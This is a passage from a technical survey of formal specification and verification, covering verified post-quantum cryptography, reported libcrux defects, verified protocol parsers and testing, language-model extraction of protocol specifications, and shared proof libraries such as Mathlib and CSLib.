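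Ho and colleagues did specify FrodoKEM's function, and their proof exposed a different mistake. When a receiver opens a ciphertext, the algorithm encrypts the result again and compares the two versions, to detect tampering. The comparison should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It collected all differences in a 16-bit number d, subtracted 1, shifted the result right by 8 bits and kept the lowest 8. For equal arrays, d = 0, the subtraction wraps round to a row of ones, and the answer is 255. For very different arrays d can be 65,535, and then

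65,534 / 256, rounded down, is also 255.

The function would have accepted a forgery as genuine. Shifting by 16 bits corrects this. Tests with untampered ciphertexts would all have passed, because the two versions are then equal. A related fault reached users of another library, wolfSSL, which compared only 1,536 of the 1,568 bytes in a ciphertext for one version of ML-KEM, according to Julia's advisory *JLSEC-2026-693*.

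### Secret-independent timing

Correct code can still leak a key through its running time if it branches on a secret bit or looks up a table at a secret position. Programmers avoid both, as well as instructions such as division that take longer for some numbers. The usual requirement compares two runs:

for all x, k1 and k2: Trace(x, k1) = Trace(x, k2).

Here x is the public input, k1 and k2 are two secrets, and Trace lists the branches, the memory addresses and the operands of variable-time instructions. This condition is also a shared specification, because it has the same form for every primitive.

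ML-KEM constantly needs remainders modulo 3329, which normally take a division. SymCrypt's code uses the number 1,290,168, which is 2^32 / 3329 rounded up. In simplified form, for x below 6,658:

q = x · 1,290,168 / 2^32, rounded down

r = x − 3329·q

Dividing by 2^32 takes only a bit shift. For x = 5,000 and Kyber's modulus of 3,329, the quotient q is 1 and the remainder r is 1,671. Several early implementations of Kyber, including one by its designers, divided secret numbers directly, a vulnerability known as KyberSlash. Bhargavan and colleagues came across it while verifying their own Rust version, whose types forbid dividing secrets.

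Checking the source code is not enough, because a compiler may add branches to branch-free code. In the forum thread *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705*, about a timing flaw in RustCrypto's ML-DSA, a developer complains that compilers offer almost no tools to prevent this. Cryspen's *libcrux* documentation warns that nobody has verified the compiled programs against such leaks. Microsoft and Philipp test compiled code for them. Amazon proves the condition for its assembly, which doesn't go through a compiler. The guarantee still depends on the processor executing instructions in time that doesn't vary with their data, as RISC-V's Zkt extension requires for certain instructions.

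### Security against an attacker

A correct, leak-free implementation of a weak algorithm is still insecure. Security proofs are about the algorithm and are framed as a game. For ML-KEM, the attacker sees a public key and a ciphertext, then receives either the key hidden in the ciphertext or random bytes, and has to guess which. Before guessing, the attacker may see the result of decapsulating any other ciphertext. The algorithm is IND-CCA secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than guessing at random.

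Almeida et al. gave machine-checked proofs of this for the draft ML-KEM standard, assuming that a problem about noisy linear equations is hard, which nobody has proved. They also showed that two implementations in Jasmin, a language close to assembly, compute the specified function and follow the timing rules, so their work covers all three layers. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* reports that a version as fast as unverified code is on its way into Signal's servers, for looking up contacts privately.

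A security proof about a cryptographic standard applies to every implementation that computes the same function, so each algorithm needs only one such proof. The proof assumes an attacker who sees outputs but not running times, so resistance to timing attacks needs a separate proof.

| Project | Function computed | Secret-independent timing | Security against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Proved | Proved for source code | Not proved |
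| Fiat-Cryptography | Proved for modular arithmetic | Straight-line code, no separate proof | Not proved |
| s2n-bignum and Amazon's post-quantum assembly | Proved | Proved for machine code | Not proved |
| Apple's ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Proved, except for some message lengths | Tested | Not proved |
| SymCrypt's Rust code | Proved | Tested | Not proved |
| curve25519-dalek and chacha20 | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
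| libcrux | Proved for some modules | Checked in source code | Not proved |
| ML-KEM in Jasmin | Proved | Proved | Proved |

*ShannonProver* (2026) concludes that AI agents can also do a substantial part of the proofs in the third layer, although their success at splitting a large proof into manageable lemmas still depends strongly on the model. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) presents a Lean library with security theorems for 172 protocols and constructions, 110 of which start from Rust code.

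### Thirteen defects in libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen's libcrux is a Rust library that combines code from HACL* with newer code verified through hax. Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal use its ML-KEM. In 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published a series of defects in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a related encryption library. The firm sells audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, but it gives line numbers and counterexamples that anyone can check. Its founder sorts thirteen defects in Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs:

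| Defect | Where it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 fallback on some Arm processors | Unverified code | Wrong keys, invalid signatures |
| Byte order differed between versions | Unverified code | Decryption failures in Signal |
| No check for an all-zero X25519 result | Unverified code | Attacker can force a predictable secret |
| 32-bit message counter | Unverified code | Reuses one-time values after 4.3 billion messages |
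| ECDSA signatures not normalised | Unverified code | Anyone can make a second valid signature |
| Extra step in Ed25519 key generation | Unverified wrapper | Loses 5 of 256 random bits |
| Decryption error not passed on | Unverified wrapper | One bad message crashes the program |
| Wrong bound in ML-DSA verification | Unverified code | Accepts signatures the standard rejects |
| Late check in ML-DSA decoding | Unverified code | Accepts malformed signatures |
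| Wrong constant in ML-KEM decompression | Specification | None on running code |
| Missing inverse transform in ML-KEM encryption | Specification | None on running code |
| Lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in 1 bit | Proof | None on running code |
| Multiplication defined as x·x instead of x·y | Specification of a processor instruction | None on running code |

An unverified line in the ML-DSA code disabled a check by using the wrong bound. For the smallest version of the algorithm, a verifier must reject any signature with an entry of 130,994 or more. The code used 262,066 instead. Because the encoding cannot hold entries above 131,072, the check never rejected anything.

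The formal specification itself contains the wrong constant. ML-KEM shortens ciphertexts by rounding numbers to d bits, and decompression approximately reverses this by computing 3329·x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest integer. Rounding this way with integer division requires first adding half the divisor, which is 2^(d−1). The specification instead adds 1,664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and is the correct constant for compression. With d = 1 and x = 0, the result is 832 instead of 0.

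The Rust code follows the standard, so trying to prove that it matches the specification would have failed and exposed this defect. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong about this defect when it argues, in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), that finished proofs would only have shown agreement with a wrong definition. The defect survived because the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant modules without checking them. The false lemma survived for the same reason, although the project's status page listed its module as fully verified.

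Running every proof, however, would not have revealed the multiplication defect. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the proofs relied on unproved axioms about the instruction, while the faulty definition was hidden from the solver. The axioms described the correct product, so they contradict the definition until someone corrects it. If the proofs used only these axioms, they should still hold after the correction.

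Bhargavan, who leads Cryspen, replied on 12 February 2026 that the SHA-3 fault was his own mistake, in a path that the test machines never used, and that another defect was in an unverified wrapper. He said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the four defects in specifications and proofs only after this reply. For HACL*, Bhargavan counts two specification errors over nine years and says that most other reports concerned the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code.

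The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) complains that Cryspen corrected the SHA-3 fault without announcing it, and that outsiders had to file the advisory. Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed corrections before adopting them. Cryspen has since changed its practice. Its *Security Policy* promises an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onward, and its developers corrected both ML-DSA verification faults on 4 March and credited the finder.

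Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code, but judged that Amazon documents the limits of its proofs better and runs the proofs automatically whenever the code changes. Amazon's post-quantum project documents these limits in a file that covers whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound.

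## Communication protocols and data formats

A communication protocol defines what the messages between computers look like, when a computer may send each one and how the recipient should respond. A browser has to work with servers that other companies wrote, so all of them need to follow the same protocol. In the cost model, n is as large for a protocol as for a cipher.

Protocol standards are much harder to formalise than ciphers, because most are long prose documents that permit many behaviours. The Wi-Fi standard is over 3,500 pages long (Basin, Foster and colleagues, *It Takes a Village*, 2025). By 2009 the standard for SIP, which sets up internet phone calls, had grown to 142 documents. Much of the freedom these standards allow is deliberate, since it leaves manufacturers room to compete. For example, a computer receiving data over TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data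 reliably and in order, may acknowledge each piece at once or wait for a second and acknowledge both. A formal specification that required either behaviour would reject correct programs.

The documents also contain contradictions. In the 1981 TCP standard, a diagram shows a computer answering a certain message with an ACK, but an example nine pages later shows it answering with SYN and ACK together. Programmers followed the example, and a 1989 standard corrected the diagram.

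Interpreting such documents can therefore take up most of *S*, the effort of writing the shared specification. When researchers formalised the procedure by which a 5G phone and its home network agree on a key, they spent several person-months understanding the documents, and writing the model afterwards was comparatively quick. In their analysis, they found a flaw that could have led to one customer being charged for another's usage.

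### Two laws for message formats

The format of the messages is the easiest part to formalise. A serialiser turns a message into bytes, and a parser turns bytes back into a message or rejects them. The two should satisfy these laws:

for every message m: parse(serialize(m)) = m

for every byte string b: if parse(b) = m, then serialize(m) = b

Under the first law, the recipient reads exactly what the sender wrote. Under the second, no message has more than one encoding.

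Suppose a message consists of a text preceded by its length in two bytes, with the higher byte first. In hexadecimal notation, "abc" becomes

00 03 61 62 63

because the text has three bytes and the codes of its letters are 61, 62 and 63. The parser reads the length, takes the next three bytes and returns "abc", as the first law requires. Serialising "abc" again gives the same five bytes, as the second law requires.

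Suppose an attacker sends 00 05 61 62 63, where the length prefix is 5 but only three bytes of text follow. A careless C program would read two bytes past the end of the message and might send back whatever was stored there. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library, worked this way. The second law rules out this flaw, because if the parser accepted these bytes as some message m, serialising m would have to reproduce them. But a five-byte encoding holds three bytes of text and must begin with 00 03, so no such m exists and the parser must reject the input.

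Under the second law, a parser also may not ignore extra bytes at the end and read 00 03 61 62 63 7A as "abc". An attacker could use such a parser to change a message's bytes, and therefore its hash, without changing its meaning. Formats with only one encoding per message are called non-malleable. Real parsers often report how many bytes they used, so that another message can follow. The law then applies only to those bytes.

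Both laws are generic properties that do not determine the format itself, so someone still has to specify the byte order. A parser and a serialiser that both put the lower byte first would satisfy the laws, with "abc" encoded as 03 00 61 62 63, but a program that followed the standard would read the length as 768 instead of 3.

### EverParse

With EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, engineers describe a format in a language called 3D, which resembles type definitions in C. The format above takes two lines:

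UINT16BE Length;

UINT8 Text[:byte-size Length];

"BE" stands for big-endian, meaning the most significant byte comes first. Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) point out in *3DGen* that an author could easily forget these two letters. EverParse would then generate a correct parser for the wrong format.

Fields can also constrain one another. A TCP header has a fixed part of 20 bytes, followed by options, and its DataOffset field gives the total header length in units of four bytes. The description therefore includes the condition

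20 ≤ 4·DataOffset ≤ SegmentLength.

If DataOffset is 6, the header has 24 bytes, 4 of them for options. Linux parsed these options with handwritten code that lacked a bounds check for nearly 20 years, until 2019.

EverParse generates C code from a format description, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the well-formed messages and never reads outside the input. It also proves that the code reads each byte at most once, which matters when an attacker can change the message in memory during the check. Engineers who use EverParse write no proofs, because its developers proved its building blocks correct once for all formats.

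EverParse's largest reported deployment is in Hyper-V, the Microsoft software that runs virtual machines on Windows and in the Azure cloud. A malicious virtual machine might send malformed packets to take over the host. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers of proprietary protocols specified in about 5,000 lines of 3D, from which EverParse generated more than 22,000 lines of C. The new parsers met a requirement to add less than 2 percent to the processing time per byte. Some of Microsoft's fuzzers, which test programs with random input, stopped being useful because the parsers rejected everything they sent. According to Ramananandro's talk *EverParse*, the generated code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V.

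The specifications took careful work over 18 months, partly because some of the formats had a long and poorly documented history. Public formats take much less work. Swamy and colleagues described UDP, a simple alternative to TCP, in 27 lines and the TCP header in 279. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) reports that formalising message formats by hand took half an hour for the internet protocol IPv4 and six hours for the routing protocol BGP-4.

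Dozens of standards already describe their messages formally in CDDL, a notation for messages in a general binary format called CBOR. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) formalised CBOR and CDDL and built a tool that turns CDDL descriptions into verified C or Rust. They had to adapt the published descriptions of two standards, one for signed objects and one for secure start-up, before they could prove the descriptions unambiguous. A machine-readable standard therefore saves most of the transcription, but someone still has to check the description.

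Formats that existing tools don't cover need new foundational work. ASN.1, an older notation for describing data, has several sets of encoding rules. Verified parsers existed for the rules used in security certificates, which work in whole bytes. *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for a set of rules that packs data bit by bit.

*It's the Specification, Stupid!* describes SRI International's "semantic browser", which has been applied to the PDF standard. Software parses the stylised English of a standard into a formal model and generates a reference implementation from that model. When someone proposes a change to the standard, the browser traces the effects down to the implementation and may confirm that a particular program remains correct. The article gives no figures for the accuracy of the generated models.

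### Testing QUIC servers against a formal model

A correct parser can still belong to a program that sends the wrong message at the wrong time. QUIC, a newer protocol that combines the functions of TCP with encryption, has many rules about this. McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, formalised a large part of the draft standard in a language called Ivy. Their specification is a monitor that watches packets and remembers what has happened. One rule is that no sender may use the same packet number twice. Without some details, it is:

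before a packet with number k from sender s:

require not used(s, k)

used(s, k) := true

The monitor can check real traffic, and the Ivy tool can also generate traffic from the same rules by having a solver choose random values that satisfy their requirements. If a client has used the packet numbers 0, 1 and 2, its next packet may have number 3 or 7,000, but not 1. Ordinary clients count upwards in small steps, so ordinary tests never include a jump to 7,000. One server reserved memory for every number skipped, so an attacker could have halted it with a large jump.

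The tester acts as the client, sends generated packets to a real server and checks the replies against the specification's rules for servers. This also tests the specification, because correct servers break a server rule that is too strict and reject packets generated under a client rule that is too loose. McMillan and Zuck loosened some of their rules and tightened others.

They chose the four QUIC implementations with the best results in the usual tests, which check whether different programs can talk to each other. They dropped one early because of compatibility problems. In the servers they found 27 errors:

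| Cause | Rule broken | Crash | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected order of messages | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Requirement not implemented | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Code never exercised before | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Race between a message and a timer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unexpected value in a message | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic overflow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 4 | 0 |

One server sent too many bytes and leaked the contents of its memory, much as in Heartbleed. This happened about once every 20,000 events, or 40 minutes of testing. Another failure led to the discovery of a weakness in the draft standard. An attacker who copies a client's packets and sends them from a different address, so that some copies arrive before the originals, can make the server treat the client as if it keeps changing address. The server then never sends data. A later version of the standard includes defences.

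All this took about four weeks of testing work, not counting the time spent writing the specification. But much of the standard could not be tested from outside. For example, QUIC requires certain identifiers to be unpredictable, and no finite set of packets can show that they are. The formal rules allow a server to resend lost data but do not require it, because an observer can't distinguish a packet that was never sent from one that is late. A server that never resent anything would therefore pass. The rules also leave out timing and congestion control, which slows senders down when the network is overloaded.

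The specification also had to be updated as the standard changed. McMillan and Zuck followed the standard through nine drafts, and *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025) describes extending the specification from draft 18 to draft 29, which exposed further contradictions and ambiguities.

### The formal model of TCP

Researchers had tried something similar with TCP more than a decade earlier. *Engineering with logic* argues that TCP's real standard is the behaviour of the common implementations, such as the 15,000 to 20,000 lines of C in the BSD operating system. The researchers therefore used the proof assistant HOL to write an after-the-fact specification of TCP, UDP and the Sockets API, the functions through which programs use the network.

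They then recorded several thousand traces of network activity on FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP. For each trace, a checker searched for a series of internal choices permitted by the specification, such as when a timer runs out, that would explain what the computer did. If it found none, either the specification or the operating system was wrong. The checks revealed many differences between the three systems and a number of bugs. In a later account of the work, Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues (2019) still write that it is "surprisingly obscure" what exactly these protocols are.

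Checking traces against a specification shows when it is too strict but not when it is too loose, because a specification that permitted everything would accept every trace. McMillan and Zuck say the main advantage of generating packets from the rules is that it can reveal when a specification is too loose.

Smaller models can also be useful. One standards document for SIP lists seven situations in which two messages cross in transit and cause confusion. Basin and colleagues describe a simple formal model that revealed the same seven and 42 more.

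### Security proofs for TLS 1.3

The TLS protocol encrypts web connections. After a series of attacks on older versions, its designers decided to have version 1.3 analysed before anyone deployed it, and academic teams examined the drafts as they appeared.

Some of the teams used symbolic models, in which the attacker controls the network and can read, block, change or invent any message. Encryption is assumed to be perfect, so the attacker can open a message only with the right key. Tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif then try to prove a property for any number of simultaneous connections, or find an attack. In simplified form, one such property is:

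for every server s and key k: ClientAccepts(s, k) ⇒ ServerUsed(s, k) ∨ Stolen(s)

If a client accepts k as a key shared with the server s, then s took part in the protocol with that key, unless the attacker has stolen the server's long-term secret.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 of the protocol in Tamarin. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client in a resumed session if the designers added a planned option for clients to prove their identity late. The result supported a proposal to make the client's signature cover more of the preceding messages, as it does in the final standard.

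*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* presents the group's next model, which covers draft 21. Work on the model revealed a subtler problem. A server can request the client's certificate after the connection is open, but the client gets no confirmation that the server has accepted it. The client may then act as if it is logged in while the server still treats it as anonymous. The designers left this to applications, and the standard warns that any application that needs confirmation must arrange its own.

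A second team modelled draft 18 of TLS 1.3 in ProVerif. The team also used CryptoVerif, a tool that does not assume perfect encryption, to produce the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for a draft of the protocol.

Later projects can build on these models. LURK-T extends TLS for servers that keep their secret keys in a separate service. Its designers started from the ProVerif model of draft 18. They first had to update it to the final standard, because the model left three handshake messages unencrypted (*LURK-T*, 2025). They then checked that the original properties still held and added their own protocol.

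### From protocol models to code

A model like this cannot by itself serve as the specification of a TLS program. Its messages are abstract terms, such as "the encryption of m under k", and have no bytes or lengths. The malformed message 00 05 61 62 63 does not exist in such a model, so a program with the Heartbleed flaw could still follow it. The models also omit parts of the standard. *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin* sets the standard's text beside the model and marks the sections left out, including the alerts that the two sides use to report errors. Each tool also has its own input language, so using a second tool usually means writing a second model.

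miTLS is a reference implementation of TLS 1.2, published in 2013 with security proofs for the program itself. The proofs cover both the handshake that establishes the keys and the layer that encrypts the data, but not timing leaks. The developers had to choose which of the standard's many options to support, because some were known to be insecure.

Related projects have since verified the encryption layers of TLS 1.3 and QUIC, and EverParse supplies verified parsers for TLS handshake messages. The parser proofs connect each abstract message to exactly one string of bytes, a detail that symbolic models leave out. *AutoTam* (2026) addresses the same gap by generating Tamarin models for protocol implementations.

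### Extracting specifications with language models

If most of the work is interpreting the documents, language models might reduce it. Fakhoury and colleagues had GPT-4 write 3D descriptions of 20 formats from their RFCs. A solver generated test packets from each description, and the network analyser Wireshark classified them as valid or invalid. In 11 cases, the RFC contained a constraint that Wireshark did not enforce. Seven of the formats already had handwritten descriptions, and the comparison showed that three were wrong. In two other cases, the model's description matched Wireshark's results but lacked a constraint that the handwritten one included.

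Missing constraints are also the main problem in *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (2025). Everything the system extracted from one RFC was correct, but its recall (the share of correct items it found) fell to 58.3 percent because the RFC only implied many of the constraints.

Behaviour is harder to extract than formats. Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *RFCLLM*, tested eight models on 16 protocols, each described as a set of states, such as "connected", and the events that lead from one to another. On average, the models named the next state correctly in 80 percent of cases, but they listed all the paths between two states in only 32 percent. The table gives the results of three models when asked which condition causes a given change of state:

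| Information supplied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished table of states and events | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| RFC passages chosen by a person | 28% | 29% | 23% |
| RFC passages chosen by a model | 22% | 25% | 15% |
| Nothing | 24% | 22% | 14% |

The passages barely helped. This fits a complaint in *It's the Specification, Stupid!* that language models seem to repeat what they have memorised about a standard instead of analysing its text. But the gap between the first two rows probably exaggerates the difficulty, because a model given the finished table could copy the expected wording, while an answer in its own words had to satisfy an automatic judge. Chen and colleagues also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, and much stronger models have appeared since.

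Some errors come from ambiguous documents. Under the standard for SCTP, another transport protocol, a computer answers an unexpected request with "the same parameters" as in its own original request. Each side of a connection has its own security tag, and a reasonable reader may pick the wrong one. A program that used the wrong tag would let an attacker inject forged packets and take over the connection. The sentence alone doesn't give a model, or a person who doesn't know how the tags work, enough information to choose the right one.

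The output therefore needs human review, which is easier if the reviewer can see where each part came from. *RFSeek and Ye Shall Find* (2025) presents a tool that draws a protocol's states and events as a diagram and links every element to the RFC passage that supports it.

### What each implementation still has to specify

Implementations of a protocol can share almost all of their specifications of message formats, security goals and the rules that an observer can check on the network. Implementations of QUIC or TLS differ mainly in the options they support, their timing, their memory limits and the functions they offer to applications. Two implementations that make the same choices could share specifications of these as well.

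One choice is how to treat senders that break the rules. An old internet maxim is that programs should be liberal in what they accept, and many tolerate slightly malformed messages to stay compatible. Such programs violate the second round-trip law. Ramananandro advises being "paranoid" about incoming data and asks standards writers to publish formal descriptions of their formats, so that programmers have less reason to guess.

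The largest part left to specify is what a message means to the application. A web server can use a shared specification to check that a request to delete account 7 is well formed, but not to check whether the sender may delete the account. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) puts access rules into the format description, so that EverParse generates a parser that accepts only authorised requests. Someone still has to write the access rules for each service.

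## Shared libraries of mathematics and computer science

Proof assistants have libraries that define notions such as a sorted list or a shortest route. Many programs sort lists or search for routes, but no standards body defines these notions, so their formal specifications cannot follow a published standard as those of ciphers and protocols do. Once people have written and reviewed a definition in a library, anyone can use it to specify a program.

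### Sorting, merging and top-k selection

The specification of merge sort required the output to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input. A library can define both notions for lists in general. Let xs[i] be the element at position i of the list xs, and count(x, xs) the number of times x occurs in it. Then:

Sorted(xs) holds if xs[i] ≤ xs[j] for all positions i < j

Perm(xs, ys) holds if count(x, xs) = count(x, ys) for all x

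The same definitions also specify merging, which combines two sorted lists into one. With ++ for joining lists end to end, the requirement is:

Sorted(xs) ∧ Sorted(ys) ⇒ Sorted(merge(xs, ys)) ∧ Perm(merge(xs, ys), xs ++ ys)

Top-k selection returns the k largest elements of a list, such as the ten best scores in a game. The result, top, has to meet this condition:

there is a list rest such that Perm(top ++ rest, xs), top has k elements, and no element of rest is larger than any element of top

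For the list 5, 9, 3 and k = 2, the result 9, 5 is correct, with 3 as the rest. An author who wrote a condition from scratch might require only that the results come from the input and that no number left out is larger than any of them. A program could then return 9, 9 and still meet the condition. Perm excludes this result because no single element can be added to 9, 9 to make a permutation of 5, 9, 3.

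Authors still have to decide which order applies and what happens to ties. Suppose a program sorts numbers by their last digit. The specification allows the list 31, 12, 21 to become either 31, 21, 12 or 21, 31, 12. If numbers with the same last digit must keep their original order, the author has to add that condition.

A library can also hold alternative definitions, with proofs that connect them. For example, a sorted list can be defined by comparing each element only with the next one or by comparing all pairs, and the two definitions are equivalent if a ≤ b and b ≤ c always imply a ≤ c. Proving this equivalence also checks the definitions, since the proof would fail if one of them had its inequality reversed.

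### Mathlib and short theorem statements

Mathlib is the main mathematics library for Lean. Henson and Montesi (2026), in *Computer Science as Infrastructure*, put its size at over two million lines. Contributors propose additions in public, and experienced community members review them. Reviewers consider whether a definition matches mathematical usage, whether the library already has an equivalent one, and whether it is general enough for others to use. Contributors normally supply basic theorems about each definition, and a wrong definition often makes one of these impossible to prove. Programs called linters check for common mistakes.

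Because everyone uses the same definitions, authors can build on each other's results. A group, for example, is a set of reversible operations in which any two combine into another, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Anyone who proves that a new set of objects forms a group, such as the points of an elliptic curve, can apply all of Mathlib's theorems about groups to it. Later theorems can mention groups without defining them again.

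Two AI-written proofs from 2026 show how much the number of definitions behind a statement can vary. Fermat's Last Theorem needs very few:

for all positive integers a, b, c and n: n > 2 ⇒ a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

A reader needs to know only whole numbers, addition and powers to understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents had to define many advanced concepts, but these occur only in the proof, so nobody has to check them, as with the internal specifications of xv6. Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents had proved exactly that statement.

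The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The statement also fits on one line:

for every finite simple group G: Cyclic(G) ∨ Alternating(G) ∨ LieType(G) ∨ Sporadic(G)

But LieType stands for sixteen infinite families, and Sporadic for 26 individual groups, the largest of which has about 8·10^53 elements. A reader has to trust all these definitions. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn, 2019) gives such a statement in Lean without a proof, and defines most of the sporadic groups by listing generating elements and the equations they satisfy.

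Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a complete proof, 43.1 million lines long, that dozens of agents produced in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books and 2.05 million declarations (definitions and theorems).

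If the list in the statement left out a simple group, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. An extra group on the list would be harder to notice. For instance, if the definition of Alternating omitted the restriction to five or more symbols, the list would include the alternating group on four symbols, which is not simple, and the theorem would still be true. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Johan Commelin pointed out that the formal statement covered only half of the classification and suggested first proving the other half, that every group on the list is simple. Peiran Wu added that the proof should also show that the groups are finite. Attempting that proof would expose the faulty definition.

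*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) covers part of the list of finite simple groups, including the cyclic and alternating groups, six of the sixteen other families, and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. Höhn constructs each group and proves its size and that it is simple. Size alone does not identify every group, because two of the families contain different groups of equal size. Höhn distinguishes these by counting the types of elements that give the identity when applied twice.

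A library needs more review than the proof of a single theorem, because any of its definitions may appear in someone's later theorem. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes an AI-written library of about 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Every declaration links to the passage it formalises, which makes checking easier, but agents can write definitions much faster than people can compare them with the text.

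### CSLib's shared definitions

CSLib is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, and it builds on Mathlib. Its two parts are a collection of definitions and theorems and a set of tools for verifying ordinary code.

One of its most widely used definitions is the labelled transition system. It consists of a set of states, a set of labels, and a relation that determines which steps are possible, written Tr(s, label, s′) for a step from s to s′. Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, use it to describe two vending machines:

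- Machine A takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee.
- Machine B takes a coin and at that moment settles on tea or coffee itself.

Both machines can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so a specification that compares only sequences can't distinguish them. Bisimilarity is a stricter equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if every step from either one has a matching step from the other, with the same label, and the resulting states are also bisimilar. The machines are not bisimilar because, after the coin, machine A can still deliver either drink, while machine B can deliver only one.

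Other parts of CSLib reuse these definitions. An automaton, for example, is a transition system with starting and accepting states. A standard theorem is that any automaton with a choice of next steps has an equivalent one without choices. Henson and Montesi's proof is essentially one call to an automatic tool, which uses the library's existing theorems about transition systems.

Girlando and Montesi did something similar for modal logics, which can express properties such as "after every coin, both drinks are possible". CSLib had separate code for two of these logics. Girlando and Montesi wrote a general framework and derived both logics from it, which reduced the code specific to one from 686 lines to 224 and to the other from 980 to 596. These figures exclude the framework itself, which corresponds to *S* in the cost model, so the overall saving depends on how many more logics use it.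 The framework also took several attempts to design.

### Counting the steps of merge sort

To reason about running time, CSLib can attach a counter to a function's result. The programmer places a mark in front of each operation that should cost one unit, and when functions call one another, their costs add up. In the merge sort example by Barrett and colleagues, the only mark is on the comparison x ≤ y in the merging step. For a list xs of n elements, their second theorem is

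time(mergeSort xs) ≤ n · ⌈log2 n⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. To sort 7, 2, 4, the function splits the list into 7 and 2, 4. Sorting the second part takes one comparison. Merging takes two more, of 7 with 2 and of 7 with 4. The total is 3, and the bound is 3 · 2 = 6.

The theorem limits only the number of marks that the program passes. If the programmer forgot the mark, the counter would stay at zero, and Lean would accept a proof that merge sort needs no comparisons. A misplaced mark is harder to notice. Insertion sort can take 28 comparisons for eight elements, more than the bound of 8 · 3 = 24. If the programmer marked each insertion instead of each comparison, the counter would show 8, and insertion sort would seem to meet the bound.

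A reader can understand what the correctness theorem guarantees without reading the body of the function. Understanding the theorem about time requires reading the body, because the marks in it are part of the specification. The marks in the example do not count the work of splitting and copying lists. Barrett and colleagues plan to add explicit models of a computer's steps, partly because marks cannot be used to prove that no algorithm beats a certain limit.

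### Boole

The second part of CSLib centres on its intermediate verification language, Boole. Boole is embedded in Lean, so the specification of a program can use definitions from CSLib and Mathlib. Consider a loop that starts with i = 0, adds 1 to i as long as i < n, and should end with i = n. The author states the requirement n ≥ 0 and the invariant i ≤ n, which must hold before and after every round. In simplified form, the following statements remain to be proved:

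1. n ≥ 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ n (the invariant holds at the start)
2. i ≤ n ∧ i < n ⇒ i + 1 ≤ n (each round preserves it)
3. i ≤ n ∧ not (i < n) ⇒ i = n (the result is correct)

Without the requirement, the first statement would fail for n = −1, and so would the program, which would end with i = 0. A person, an automatic tool or an AI agent can prove the three statements in Lean.

When Barrett and colleagues described Boole in February 2026, the tool that generates such statements was a prototype. Much of the rest of CSLib was also still a plan:

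| Part | Available in 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Models and logics | Transition systems, automata, a language for concurrent processes, small functional languages, modal logics | Database theory, distributed systems and many further models of computation |
| Algorithms | Some, with bounds on their running time | All that a typical computer science graduate is likely to meet |
| Ordinary code | Boole and a prototype generator of proof goals | Translators from languages such as Rust and C++, and verified Boole versions of the algorithms |

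The translators matter most for everyday software. Until they exist, a programmer who wants to apply CSLib's definitions to a Rust program has to connect the program to Lean another way, as the SymCrypt team did with its own tools.

### Building a library from finished proofs

People write most library code by hand, and they have to notice which parts of a finished project would be useful elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERIBASE*, automated this for Lean. Their system, VeriBase, works in three phases:

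1. *Proving.* An AI agent receives programming tasks with formal specifications, writes the code and proves it correct. It solved 3,835 of 4,191 tasks.
2. *Generalisation.* The agent splits each solution into smaller functions and theorems and replaces details of the task with parameters.
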